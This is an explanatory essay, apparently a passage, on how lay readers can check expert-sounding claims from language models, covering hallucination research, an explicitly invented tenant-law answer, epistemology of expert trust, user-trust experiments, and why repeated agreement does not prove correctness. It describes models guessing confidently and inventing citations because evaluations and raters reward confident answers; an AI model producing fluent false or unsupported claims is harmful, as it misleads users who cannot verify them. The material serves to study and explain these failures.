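# Checking expert-sounding claims from language models against external constraints

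## What an expert claim has to satisfy

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer legal, medical, mathematical and financial questions with the section numbers, dosages, case names and formulas that a specialist would use. Some of what they write is false, and the false parts read much like the true ones. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says that the models' mathematical answers "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

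Someone who could have worked out an answer alone can judge it by reading it. Most people ask because they could not, so they need some other justification for relying on the answer. Patients have always had this problem with doctors, and jurors with expert witnesses. It now arises many times a day with language models, for people who have no doctor or witness present to question.

### Why plausible text can be false

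A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing writing, adjusting it until its probabilities fit that writing as closely as possible. This stage, called pretraining, favors true sentences over false ones only to the extent that they are easier to predict.

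Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear over and over in the training text. They are less reliable on facts that seldom appear, such as an obscure person's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. This is consistent with good prediction, since a date does come next in such a sentence, and a good predictor with no information about which date will spread its probability over many. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the same model can predict existing text or generate new text, though the two tasks have different aims. Spreading probability over many dates is sensible when the aim is prediction, but when the model generates text, it yields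 a false statement about somebody's birthday.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. They use the model as a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are small when false variants far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match the training text. The classifier mislabels many texts when no pattern separates true from false, as with birthdays, so the model must produce many falsehoods there too. In their simplified setting, if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained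 model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The theorem covers pretraining only. Later training reduces errors considerably but has a bias of its own. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters, whose preferences steer much of this training, often favour confident and fluent answers over hedged ones. Most standard tests also mark "I don't know" as wrong, so a model loses nothing by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined many and made far fewer errors.

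### Claims, constraints and checks

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. An answer of a few sentences usually contains many claims, and there is little point in judging the whole answer true or false when it contains both true and false claims. Researchers who measure accuracy therefore often split answers up. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes FActScore as breaking a text into "atomic claims" and verifying each one against a knowledge source.

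An external constraint is a condition that a claim must meet and that does not come from the model or its text. Examples are the wording of a statute, the contents of a cited article, the rules of arithmetic and the reading on a thermometer. An external check compares a claim with an external constraint, and its result does not depend on the model that made the claim. Looking up the statute on a government website is an external check. Asking the same model whether it is sure is not, and neither is checking whether its answer is self-consistent, because a self-consistent answer can be entirely false.

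A hallucination is a fluent statement from a language model that is false or not supported by the source it cites. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations more narrowly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also counts content that contradicts itself. Unsupported statements belong in the definition because a true sentence can cite a work that never mentions the matter, and a reader who passes that citation on to a judge or an editor is still in trouble.

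### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat, the landlord keeps the $1,800 deposit, and the tenant asks a language model what to do. The answer below is invented, including the statute and the case in it.

> Section 42(3) of the Residential Tenancies Act required your landlord to return your deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. Your tenancy ended on 31 March, so the deadline was 30 April. In *Harlow v. Dene Properties* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that "a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits every deduction". You are also owed a penalty of twice the deposit, which brings your claim to $5,400. The next step is to send a written demand, since most landlords pay once they get one, and then to sue if you have heard nothing after 14 days.

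These five sentences contain at least ten claims.

| Claim | What would settle it | Kind of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The Act has a section 42(3) | The official text of the Act | Existence |
| Section 42(3) sets a limit of 30 days from the end of the tenancy | The wording in force on 31 March | Support |
| The tenancy ended on 31 March | The lease, a receipt for the keys | Empirical |
| Thirty days from 31 March is 30 April | A date calculation | Formal |
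| The Court of Appeal decided *Harlow* in 2011 | The law reports | Existence |
| The court held what the quotation attributes to it | The reported judgment | Support |
| The law adds a penalty of twice the deposit | The statute, at a place the answer does not name | Support |
| $1,800 plus twice $1,800 is $5,400 | Arithmetic | Formal |
| Most landlords pay after a written demand | A count of what landlords did | Empirical |
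| The tenant should write first and sue after 14 days | Court rules and professional judgment | Normative |

Existence is the easiest constraint to check. The tenant can find out in a few minutes, with no legal training, whether the cited thing is real. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, chose to measure invented references in scientific papers because a reference either leads to a real work by compatible authors or does not, whereas judging a technical statement often takes an expert. Existence also matters for packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the package names that five models mentioned were hallucinations.

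Checking that a source supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists, because somebody has to read it. Section 42(3) may exist but cover a different subject, such as parking. It may have set a 30-day limit until the legislature shortened it last year. The sentence quoted from *Harlow* may appear in the judgment, but as part of an argument by the tenant's lawyer that the court rejected. The penalty is harder still to check because the answer gives no source for it, so the tenant must first work out where such a rule would be.

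Formal constraints come from logic, arithmetic, units of measurement and the calendar. Language models used to break them in surprisingly simple cases. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times in 2025 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time (the correct answer is 1). Newer models mostly get such things right, and a reader can redo the calculation anyway. But the result still depends on the premises. If the invented statute gave a wronged tenant only twice the deposit in total, the correct figure would be $3,600, even though the addition in the answer was right.

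Empirical constraints are matters of observation or measurement. The tenant knows better than any lawyer when the tenancy ended, because the tenant either has a receipt for the keys or clearly remembers not getting one. The remark about most landlords is also empirical, though it is easy to miss because it appears as part of the advice. Checking it would require following up a fair sample of demand letters, which perhaps nobody has ever done. Empirical constraints matter far more in medicine than they do here, since whether a dose is safe depends on what happens to patients who take it.

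The remaining constraint is normative and applies to the advice itself. A recommendation is neither true nor false, but it contains a claim that is, namely that the step meets the standards of people who do this work competently. Some of these standards are written down. For example, a court may require a letter before it will hear a case, and the tenant can check that by reading the rule. The rest are matters of professional judgment. Two good housing lawyers might disagree about whether to still wait 14 days after learning that the landlord is about to sell the building and move abroad, though both would reject advice to break into the landlord's office and take the money. No document or calculation settles the disputed part, so the tenant may need a lawyer.

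A single claim often has to meet several constraints at once. A source has to exist to support a claim, and the total of $5,400 is right only if both the arithmetic and the penalty rule are right. Suppose nine of the ten claims are true and the penalty is a hallucination. A careful tenant who looks up the section, finds the case, and redoes the sum finds no error and sues for three times what the law allows.

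### Rare errors in mostly correct text

Readers increasingly have to deal with answers of that sort, in which nearly everything is right. The most capable models of late 2026 are right far more often than those of 2023. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely made up a reference. They also retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models, and 44 percent of the findings had largely ceased to hold. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out that their work is a blog post without peer review, but the drop in fake references is large enough to allow for considerable error in the details.

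Other failures have shrunk less. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche subjects and invented package names as weakened but still present. The lowest rate of invented package names in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 3.63 percent, is about the same as the best result for a 2024 model, although the five models it tested include small, cheap ones and none from the second half of 2026. The leading model in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) scored only 54 on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and hallucination on a scale from −100 to +100. An update can also increase factual errors. In October 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. OpenAI reported that the revised model made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six measures,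 though fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

A low error rate per claim also means a higher error rate per document. OpenAI's tests of an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, found that 0.8 percent of claims were incorrect and 5.8 percent of responses had at least one major error, according to the news site Aigazine. An AI model did the grading, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but a gap like this is expected. If each of ten claims has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the answer has a nearly 10 percent chance of containing a false claim. Russinovich and colleagues found the same effect in conference proceedings. Usually fewer than 1 percent of the references in the proceedings they examined were bad, yet in 2025 about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference,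 had two or more that were probably hallucinated. The effect also appears in court filings, where lawyers still discover hallucinations every month, according to Keckley (2026) in *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability*.

Spot checks are much less likely to catch an error when few claims are false. When 55 percent of references were fake, a reader who looked up three at random had about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one fake. When 1 percent of claims are false, three random checks turn up no errors about 97 percent of the time, and after months of clean results, a reader going by experience has less and less reason to check at all. In the tenant's answer, which had one false claim among ten, three random checks would miss it 70 percent of the time.

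## How non-experts judge experts, and which signs fail for language models

The tenant in the invented example can check some of the answer's claims but has to take the rest on trust. People have always trusted specialists this way, mostly with good results. Philosophers have tried to explain when such trust is reasonable, but their accounts rely on facts about human experts that do not hold for language models.

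### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* by noting how many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburetor. He could investigate any one of these beliefs, but not all of them in one lifetime. He probably also lacks the ability to check some of them, such as relativity, since he struggled with freshman calculus. So either a large share of what people believe in a complex society is irrational, or a belief can be rational without the believer having the evidence for it.

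Hardwig takes the second option. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a statement, and a layperson, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this makes B's belief rational, even if B could not understand A's evidence. B's evidence is that A has carried out the inquiry that the question requires. A rational layperson will therefore usually defer to the expert. In a footnote, Hardwig says that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then make his own diagnosis.

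Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. But somebody did know, and Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the evidence.

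A sentence from a language model may or may not trace back to such a person. The 30-day limit in the tenant's answer might repeat what hundreds of competent lawyers have written, while *Harlow v. Dene Properties* might be a plausible case name the model made up, with no judgment that any lawyer ever read. The two sentences look alike, so the tenant cannot tell which rests on someone's inquiry. Models that search the web before answering come closer to conducting an inquiry, but the user still has to check whether the pages they found support the answer.

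### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman rejects Hardwig's description of lay trust as "blind". He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A language model user often has only one source, so there is no disagreement to warn them, but these five kinds of evidence are still the natural ones to look for.

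A user who asks a language model for reasons gets them in seconds. Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which the novice cannot assess, and exoteric ones, which the novice can. Since much of an expert's argument is esoteric, the novice can seldom follow it to its conclusion, but may still learn something from how the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but warns that well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly to almost everything and can defend a false claim as readily as a true one, so winning an argument with the user is weak evidence that its claim is true. The exoteric statements are more useful because the user can check them, as when the tenant, who cannot judge whether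 the penalty would apply, finds out whether *Harlow* exists.

Agreement is also easy to get, since anyone can put the same question to three chatbots. It adds support only to the extent that one source would have avoided another's mistake, and models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes. A human lawyer's agreement would be stronger evidence, but a tenant with a lawyer would have less need of the chatbot.

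Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree or license vouch for the holder's knowledge and methods. A model's nearest equivalent is its scores on examinations and benchmarks, which developers publish and any user can look up. These scores are real evidence about the questions tested. A medical degree is evidence of more, because its holder has also spent years with patients under supervision and has almost certainly learned to recognize an emergency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT for medical questions, that used vignettes, or short written case descriptions. The tool understated the urgency of 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8 percent of nonurgent cases that called for care at home. Vignettes leave out much of what happens between a patient and a chatbot, but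 a patient would be mistaken to treat the product's name as a credential.

Evidence of interests and biases works well for judging human experts. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can still check who sponsored a study. The developer of a language model also has an interest, because it wants customers, but knowing this does not help a user pick out the false sentences. The lack of a motive can also mislead. A listener reasonably assumes that a stranger with nothing to gain is not making up a date or a case name, but models invent such details even when nobody gains from them, as with a made-up case in a tenant's letter.

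### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. This seems circular, since a novice who could grade an expert's past answers would not need the expert. He answers that a statement only experts can judge at one time (an esoteric statement) can later become one that novices can check (an exoteric statement). Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method, even if nobody watching understands it. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car runs after a repair.

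Regular users of a language model build up a record like this when a program it wrote runs or a recipe comes out well. But many answers never become checkable by a non-expert. If the landlord pays the tenant something to end the dispute, the tenant remembers a success and never learns that the model made up the penalty. The answers users can check are also a biased sample, because they tend to concern familiar matters, while people most need help with obscure ones, where models are weaker.

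A language model's good record on one task also may not carry over to the next. Goldman infers from an expert's repeated successes that the expert has information and a method for using it, and that both will work on new questions in the field. This inference is usually safe with people because we know from experience which human abilities go together, such as understanding depreciation and being able to add. Language models combine strengths and weaknesses differently, and a model that writes working programs may miscount the letters in its own name, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

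A model's accuracy may even depend on the form of the request. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave GPT-4 the same 20 radiology cases in three formats. It made the right diagnosis in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single best guess. When it ranked five candidates, its first choice was right in 13. With so few cases the differences could easily be chance, but a radiologist who had learned to trust the model's answers in one format would not know whether to trust them in another. A track record also applies only to one version of a model. Users who had come to rely on GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 got the more error-prone October revision under the same name.

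### Fluency as a sign of competence

People who understand a subject badly usually explain it badly too. They dwell on the easy steps, hurry past the hard one, and use technical terms slightly wrongly. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer as well, who would "emphasize the wrong things". He added, "But AI has broken that signal."

Expert-sounding prose used to be a useful sign of expertise because people learned the style and the subject through the same training. To write like a cardiologist, a person had to read a lot of cardiology, and imitating one convincingly took nearly as much work as learning the subject. A language model can learn the style without learning a particular fact, because specialists' vocabulary and order of presentation recur in thousands of articles, while the fact a reader needs may appear only once.

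Suppose, for illustration, that half the proofs an editor receives are sound, and that 90 percent of the sound proofs are well written, compared with 10 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 proofs, 45 are then both sound and well written, and 5 are well written but unsound, so a well-written proof has a 90 percent chance of being sound. Now suppose a model writes all of its proofs well, but only half are sound. Good writing then leaves the editor's confidence at 50 percent, where it started. If 95 percent of the model's proofs were sound, the editor could be 95 percent confident in each one, but the writing would add nothing to that confidence and wouldn't help the editor find the other 5 percent.

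Goldman cites Scott Brewer, who writes on expert testimony, as warning that an expert's demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanor itself. Brewer had hired witnesses in mind, but the later training of language models resembles such a market because it rewards the confident tone that human raters like.

Readers may respond to fluency even when they know it means little. Psychologists have found that people are somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, for instance because of the color of the print. It is less clear how much this matters for AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the plausible concern that fluent, assured text makes people more likely to accept a machine's recommendation, but says the studies it identified did not test this directly.

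### What users do with answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

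One of their measures, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the text.

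In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase stating the model's confidence. A user who asks for more detail to judge an answer may therefore trust it more without judging it more accurately.

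The participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's explanation. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those same questions. They had some skepticism but too little knowledge to use it well.

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice from GPT-4 despite their medical knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose the 20 cases either alone or with GPT-4's advice, errors included, in one of the three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its single best guess followed it in 25 to 31 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis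 in 30 percent of cases, and those who saw a ranked list of five candidates followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent. Doctors use such lists themselves, so the lists may have misled them most because they looked most like a colleague's advice, but the experiment cannot establish this.

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but the evidence is mixed. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than those who saw the other two formats after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed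 wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a best guess.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models, and it does not require fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A short run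 of correct suggestions and the belief that they came from an AI were apparently enough to make many specialists disregard what they could see on the image, although the design does not separate the two effects.

Members of the public now make medical decisions with much less knowledge to fall back on. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41 percent of those who use AI this way said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. They can make a poor decision even when the answer is accurate. *CARE-Bench* reproduces a May 2026 reply about dizziness from ChatGPT-5.5 Extended Thinking that contained relevant medical information but did not make it easy for a lay reader to see what to do now. This is only one example, but the model is much newer than those in the experiments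 above.

Those models are old, which limits what the experiments show about late 2026. Newer models are wrong less often, so a user who believes them without checking will be misled less often. But users may be no better at spotting the remaining errors, which could well be harder to spot because more of the surrounding text is right.

### Whether users can learn when to trust

People who use language models every day often say they have learned when to trust them. Some evidence supports them. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave less credence to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am sure". They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions.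 *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a model's help if they also get training in AI literacy.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers judge which answers were right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Training may make doctors better at getting useful answers without making them better at rejecting bad ones. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for medical students and says that automation bias has received little empirical evaluation at that stage of training.

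People also need feedback to learn whom to trust, and they get the least feedback on the claims that most need checking. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the error within a minute, but a tenant given bad advice may never learn of it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, and juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. So the people who could gain most from learning when to trust a model will also find it hardest to learn.

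General suspicion would not solve the problem, because users also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median diagnostic score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual resources. The doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, and telling them to be more careful would not have helped, because they needed a way to know which suggestions to take.

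One remedy is to give users information they cannot gather themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of this approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, names ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models involved. The aid gives doctors a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. The baseline figure is in effect a track record for the task at hand, which few chatbot users have. Somebody has to produce it by comparing the model's answers with diagnoses already known to be right, and repeat the comparison when the model or the task changes.

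## Why consistency is not correctness

A user who cannot tell from the text whether an answer is right, and has no record of the model's accuracy on such questions, can still ask again. The tenant could ask the same chatbot ten times, or ask three different chatbots. If every answer gave the 30-day limit, most people would trust it more. How much more they should trust it depends on the kind of consistency and on why the answers agree.

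### Three kinds of consistency

Logical consistency means that the statements in an answer do not contradict one another. The answer about the deposit is consistent because a 30-day limit fits a deadline of 30 April, and a penalty of twice the deposit fits a total of $5,400. A contradiction would have proved that at least one statement was false. Finding none is much less informative, because a 21-day limit with a deadline of 21 April would have been just as consistent, and at most one of the two versions can be the law.

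Repeated-sample agreement means that a model gives the same answer when a user asks a question many times or rephrases it. Answers can differ because the model usually picks each token partly at random. DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday did not agree with one another, but its answers about the letters in its own name were fairly consistent and still wrong.

Cross-model agreement means that different models give the same answer. One kind of consistency can occur without the others. A model may repeat a self-contradictory answer every time, and two models may disagree even though each gives a stable answer free of contradictions.

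### Why agreement seems to show truth

Developers also rely on agreement when they use self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning from a model and returns the most common final answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, describe the idea behind it as the assumption that different lines of correct reasoning about a hard problem lead to the same answer, while errors lead to different answers.

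1. The question has one right answer and several wrong ones.
2. On this question, each attempt is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake in one attempt does not make the same mistake more likely in another.
4. Therefore, an answer that most attempts share is probably right.

If the premises hold, agreement between attempts is strong evidence that their answer is right. Suppose a question has four options, and each attempt has a 40 percent chance of picking the right one and a 20 percent chance of picking each wrong one. When two attempts agree, their shared answer is right 57 percent of the time. When five agree, it is right 91 percent of the time. Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If the 60 percent chance of error is spread evenly over 60 wrong answers instead of three, two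 matching attempts are right 96 percent of the time.

Most factual claims have one right answer, though advice often does not. Even when there is one right answer, repeated samples from one model can agree on a wrong one. The samples are independent in a narrow sense, because the program makes its random choices afresh each time, but they all come from the same probabilities. If the model gives a certain wrong answer to a question 90 percent of the time, 50 samples will mostly agree on it. Taking 50 more would measure the model's tendency more precisely without showing whether the tendency is right.

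Suppose a model always answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 20. Its answers to each question agree perfectly. A user who does not know in advance which questions it gets wrong should be 80 percent confident in an answer, whether they ask once or 50 times, because from the user's point of view the errors in repeated answers are not independent.

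Different models have different probabilities, so a second model could in principle correct the first, but only where it does not share the first model's mistake.

### Coherence and truth

The coherence theory of justification makes a similar argument about beliefs: a belief is justified if it fits well with a person's other beliefs. The standard objection is that a set of beliefs might fit together perfectly and still have no connection with the world. A carefully plotted novel, for example, is coherent but isn't reliable evidence of what happened in the time and place it describes.

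Laurence BonJour defended the coherence theory in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), though he later gave it up. He argued that an acceptable system of beliefs must give weight to beliefs that arise involuntarily, as perceptual beliefs do. New beliefs of this sort keep arriving, and any of them could upset the system. If the system still stays coherent for a long time, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world. Even if he was right, this does not help someone who samples the same model 50 times in an afternoon, because unless the model looks something up, it gets no new information between samples that could upset the answer.

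Adding a claim to a set of beliefs can make the set more coherent but less likely to be entirely true, as Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in *What Price Coherence?* (1994). In their example, a detective has good evidence that a man called Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs become more coherent because the twin explains the conflicting testimony, but they now include another claim that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true has gone down. The same can happen when a language model adds *Harlow v. Dene Properties* to an answer about section 42(3). The case fits the section and seems to support it, but the claims about the section and the case together cannot be more probable than the claim about the section alone.

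Critics objected that the detective wants to know whether Dunnit did it, and that the fit between separate pieces of evidence may well make his guilt more probable. Erik Olsson examines this claim in *Against Coherence* (2005), treating the pieces of evidence as witness reports. He argues that agreement between reports makes their content more probable only if each report has some credibility on its own and the reports are at least partly independent. He also proves that, even when both conditions hold, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

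An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 40 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 10 to 40 percent. A second witness who independently names Smith raises it to 80 percent. If the second witness copied the first, the probability stays at 40 percent. If both witnesses chose names at random, the probability stays at 10 percent even though they agree.

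In his paper on experts, Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman says agreement can add evidence without complete independence, as long as a follower is at least slightly less likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong. For language models, then, it matters how often a second sample or a second model repeats an error, which researchers can measure.

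### Consistent errors in financial questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova measured the difference between consistency and correctness at the investment company Vanguard with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions with known correct answers from each of four financial question sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams for financial analysts and market technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

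The researchers changed the questions in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing the question, translating it, adding irrelevant text or asking for the opposite. They made three variants for each kind of change. Each of the 23,170 observations covers one question, one kind of change and one test set-up. An observation's consistency score is based on the answers to the original question and the three variants. The score is 1 if all four answers match and 0 if all four differ, and the researchers call a score of at least 0.8 high.

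| | Correct | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

About 60 percent of all errors (1,213 of 2,014) are in the high-consistency group. Keeping only this group would lower the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent, but it would also discard 2,378 answers, two thirds of which are correct.

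Consistent answers are more accurate than inconsistent ones. The high-consistency group contains almost 90 percent of all observations but only 60 percent of the errors. If consistency had nothing to do with correctness, the group would contain almost 90 percent of the errors too. But about one in 17 consistent answers is still wrong, and the consistency score doesn't distinguish these from the correct ones.

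The paper also argues that a stricter threshold would not help, since consistent errors make up 7.2 percent of observations at a threshold of 0.5 and still 5.05 percent at a threshold of 1. Much of this follows from the scoring formula, which gives three matching multiple-choice answers out of four a score of only about 0.59 and allows no score between that and 1. Any threshold of 0.6 or higher therefore requires all four answers to match. The flat curve is weak evidence of robustness, although a user who already has four matching answers cannot demand more agreement from them.

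The model gave the identical wrong answer to all the variants in 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors (77.7 percent), a pattern the paper calls complete answer collapse. The share should be close to 100 percent by the formula for multiple-choice questions, so the two measures probably treat some answers differently, perhaps because only one of them counts two ways of writing an answer as the same. Oddly, none of the 67 consistent errors with added irrelevant text counts as collapsed either, while the share for every other kind of change is between 68 and 100 percent. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but most of these errors were clearly not random slips that another attempt would have corrected.

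In FinQA, where the model has to calculate a number, 271 of the 327 errors (83 percent) were consistent. On the easier of the two analyst exams, where it has only a few options to choose from, 48 percent were. One might expect the opposite, since a calculation can produce many more wrong answers. But a model may, for example, take the wrong row from a table every time and then do the arithmetic correctly.

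The 23,170 observations come from only about 800 questions, so one question that a model misunderstands can count as an error many times. All the questions are financial, and the proportions could be quite different in law or medicine.

### Fifty samples per question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used harder questions and many more samples. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each combination of question, model and prompt type. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

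GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its samples for 77 percent of the GPQA entries. Its majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those entries and 52 percent of all entries, so high agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Its majority answers were wrong 48 percent of the time overall and 36 percent of the time when agreement was high.

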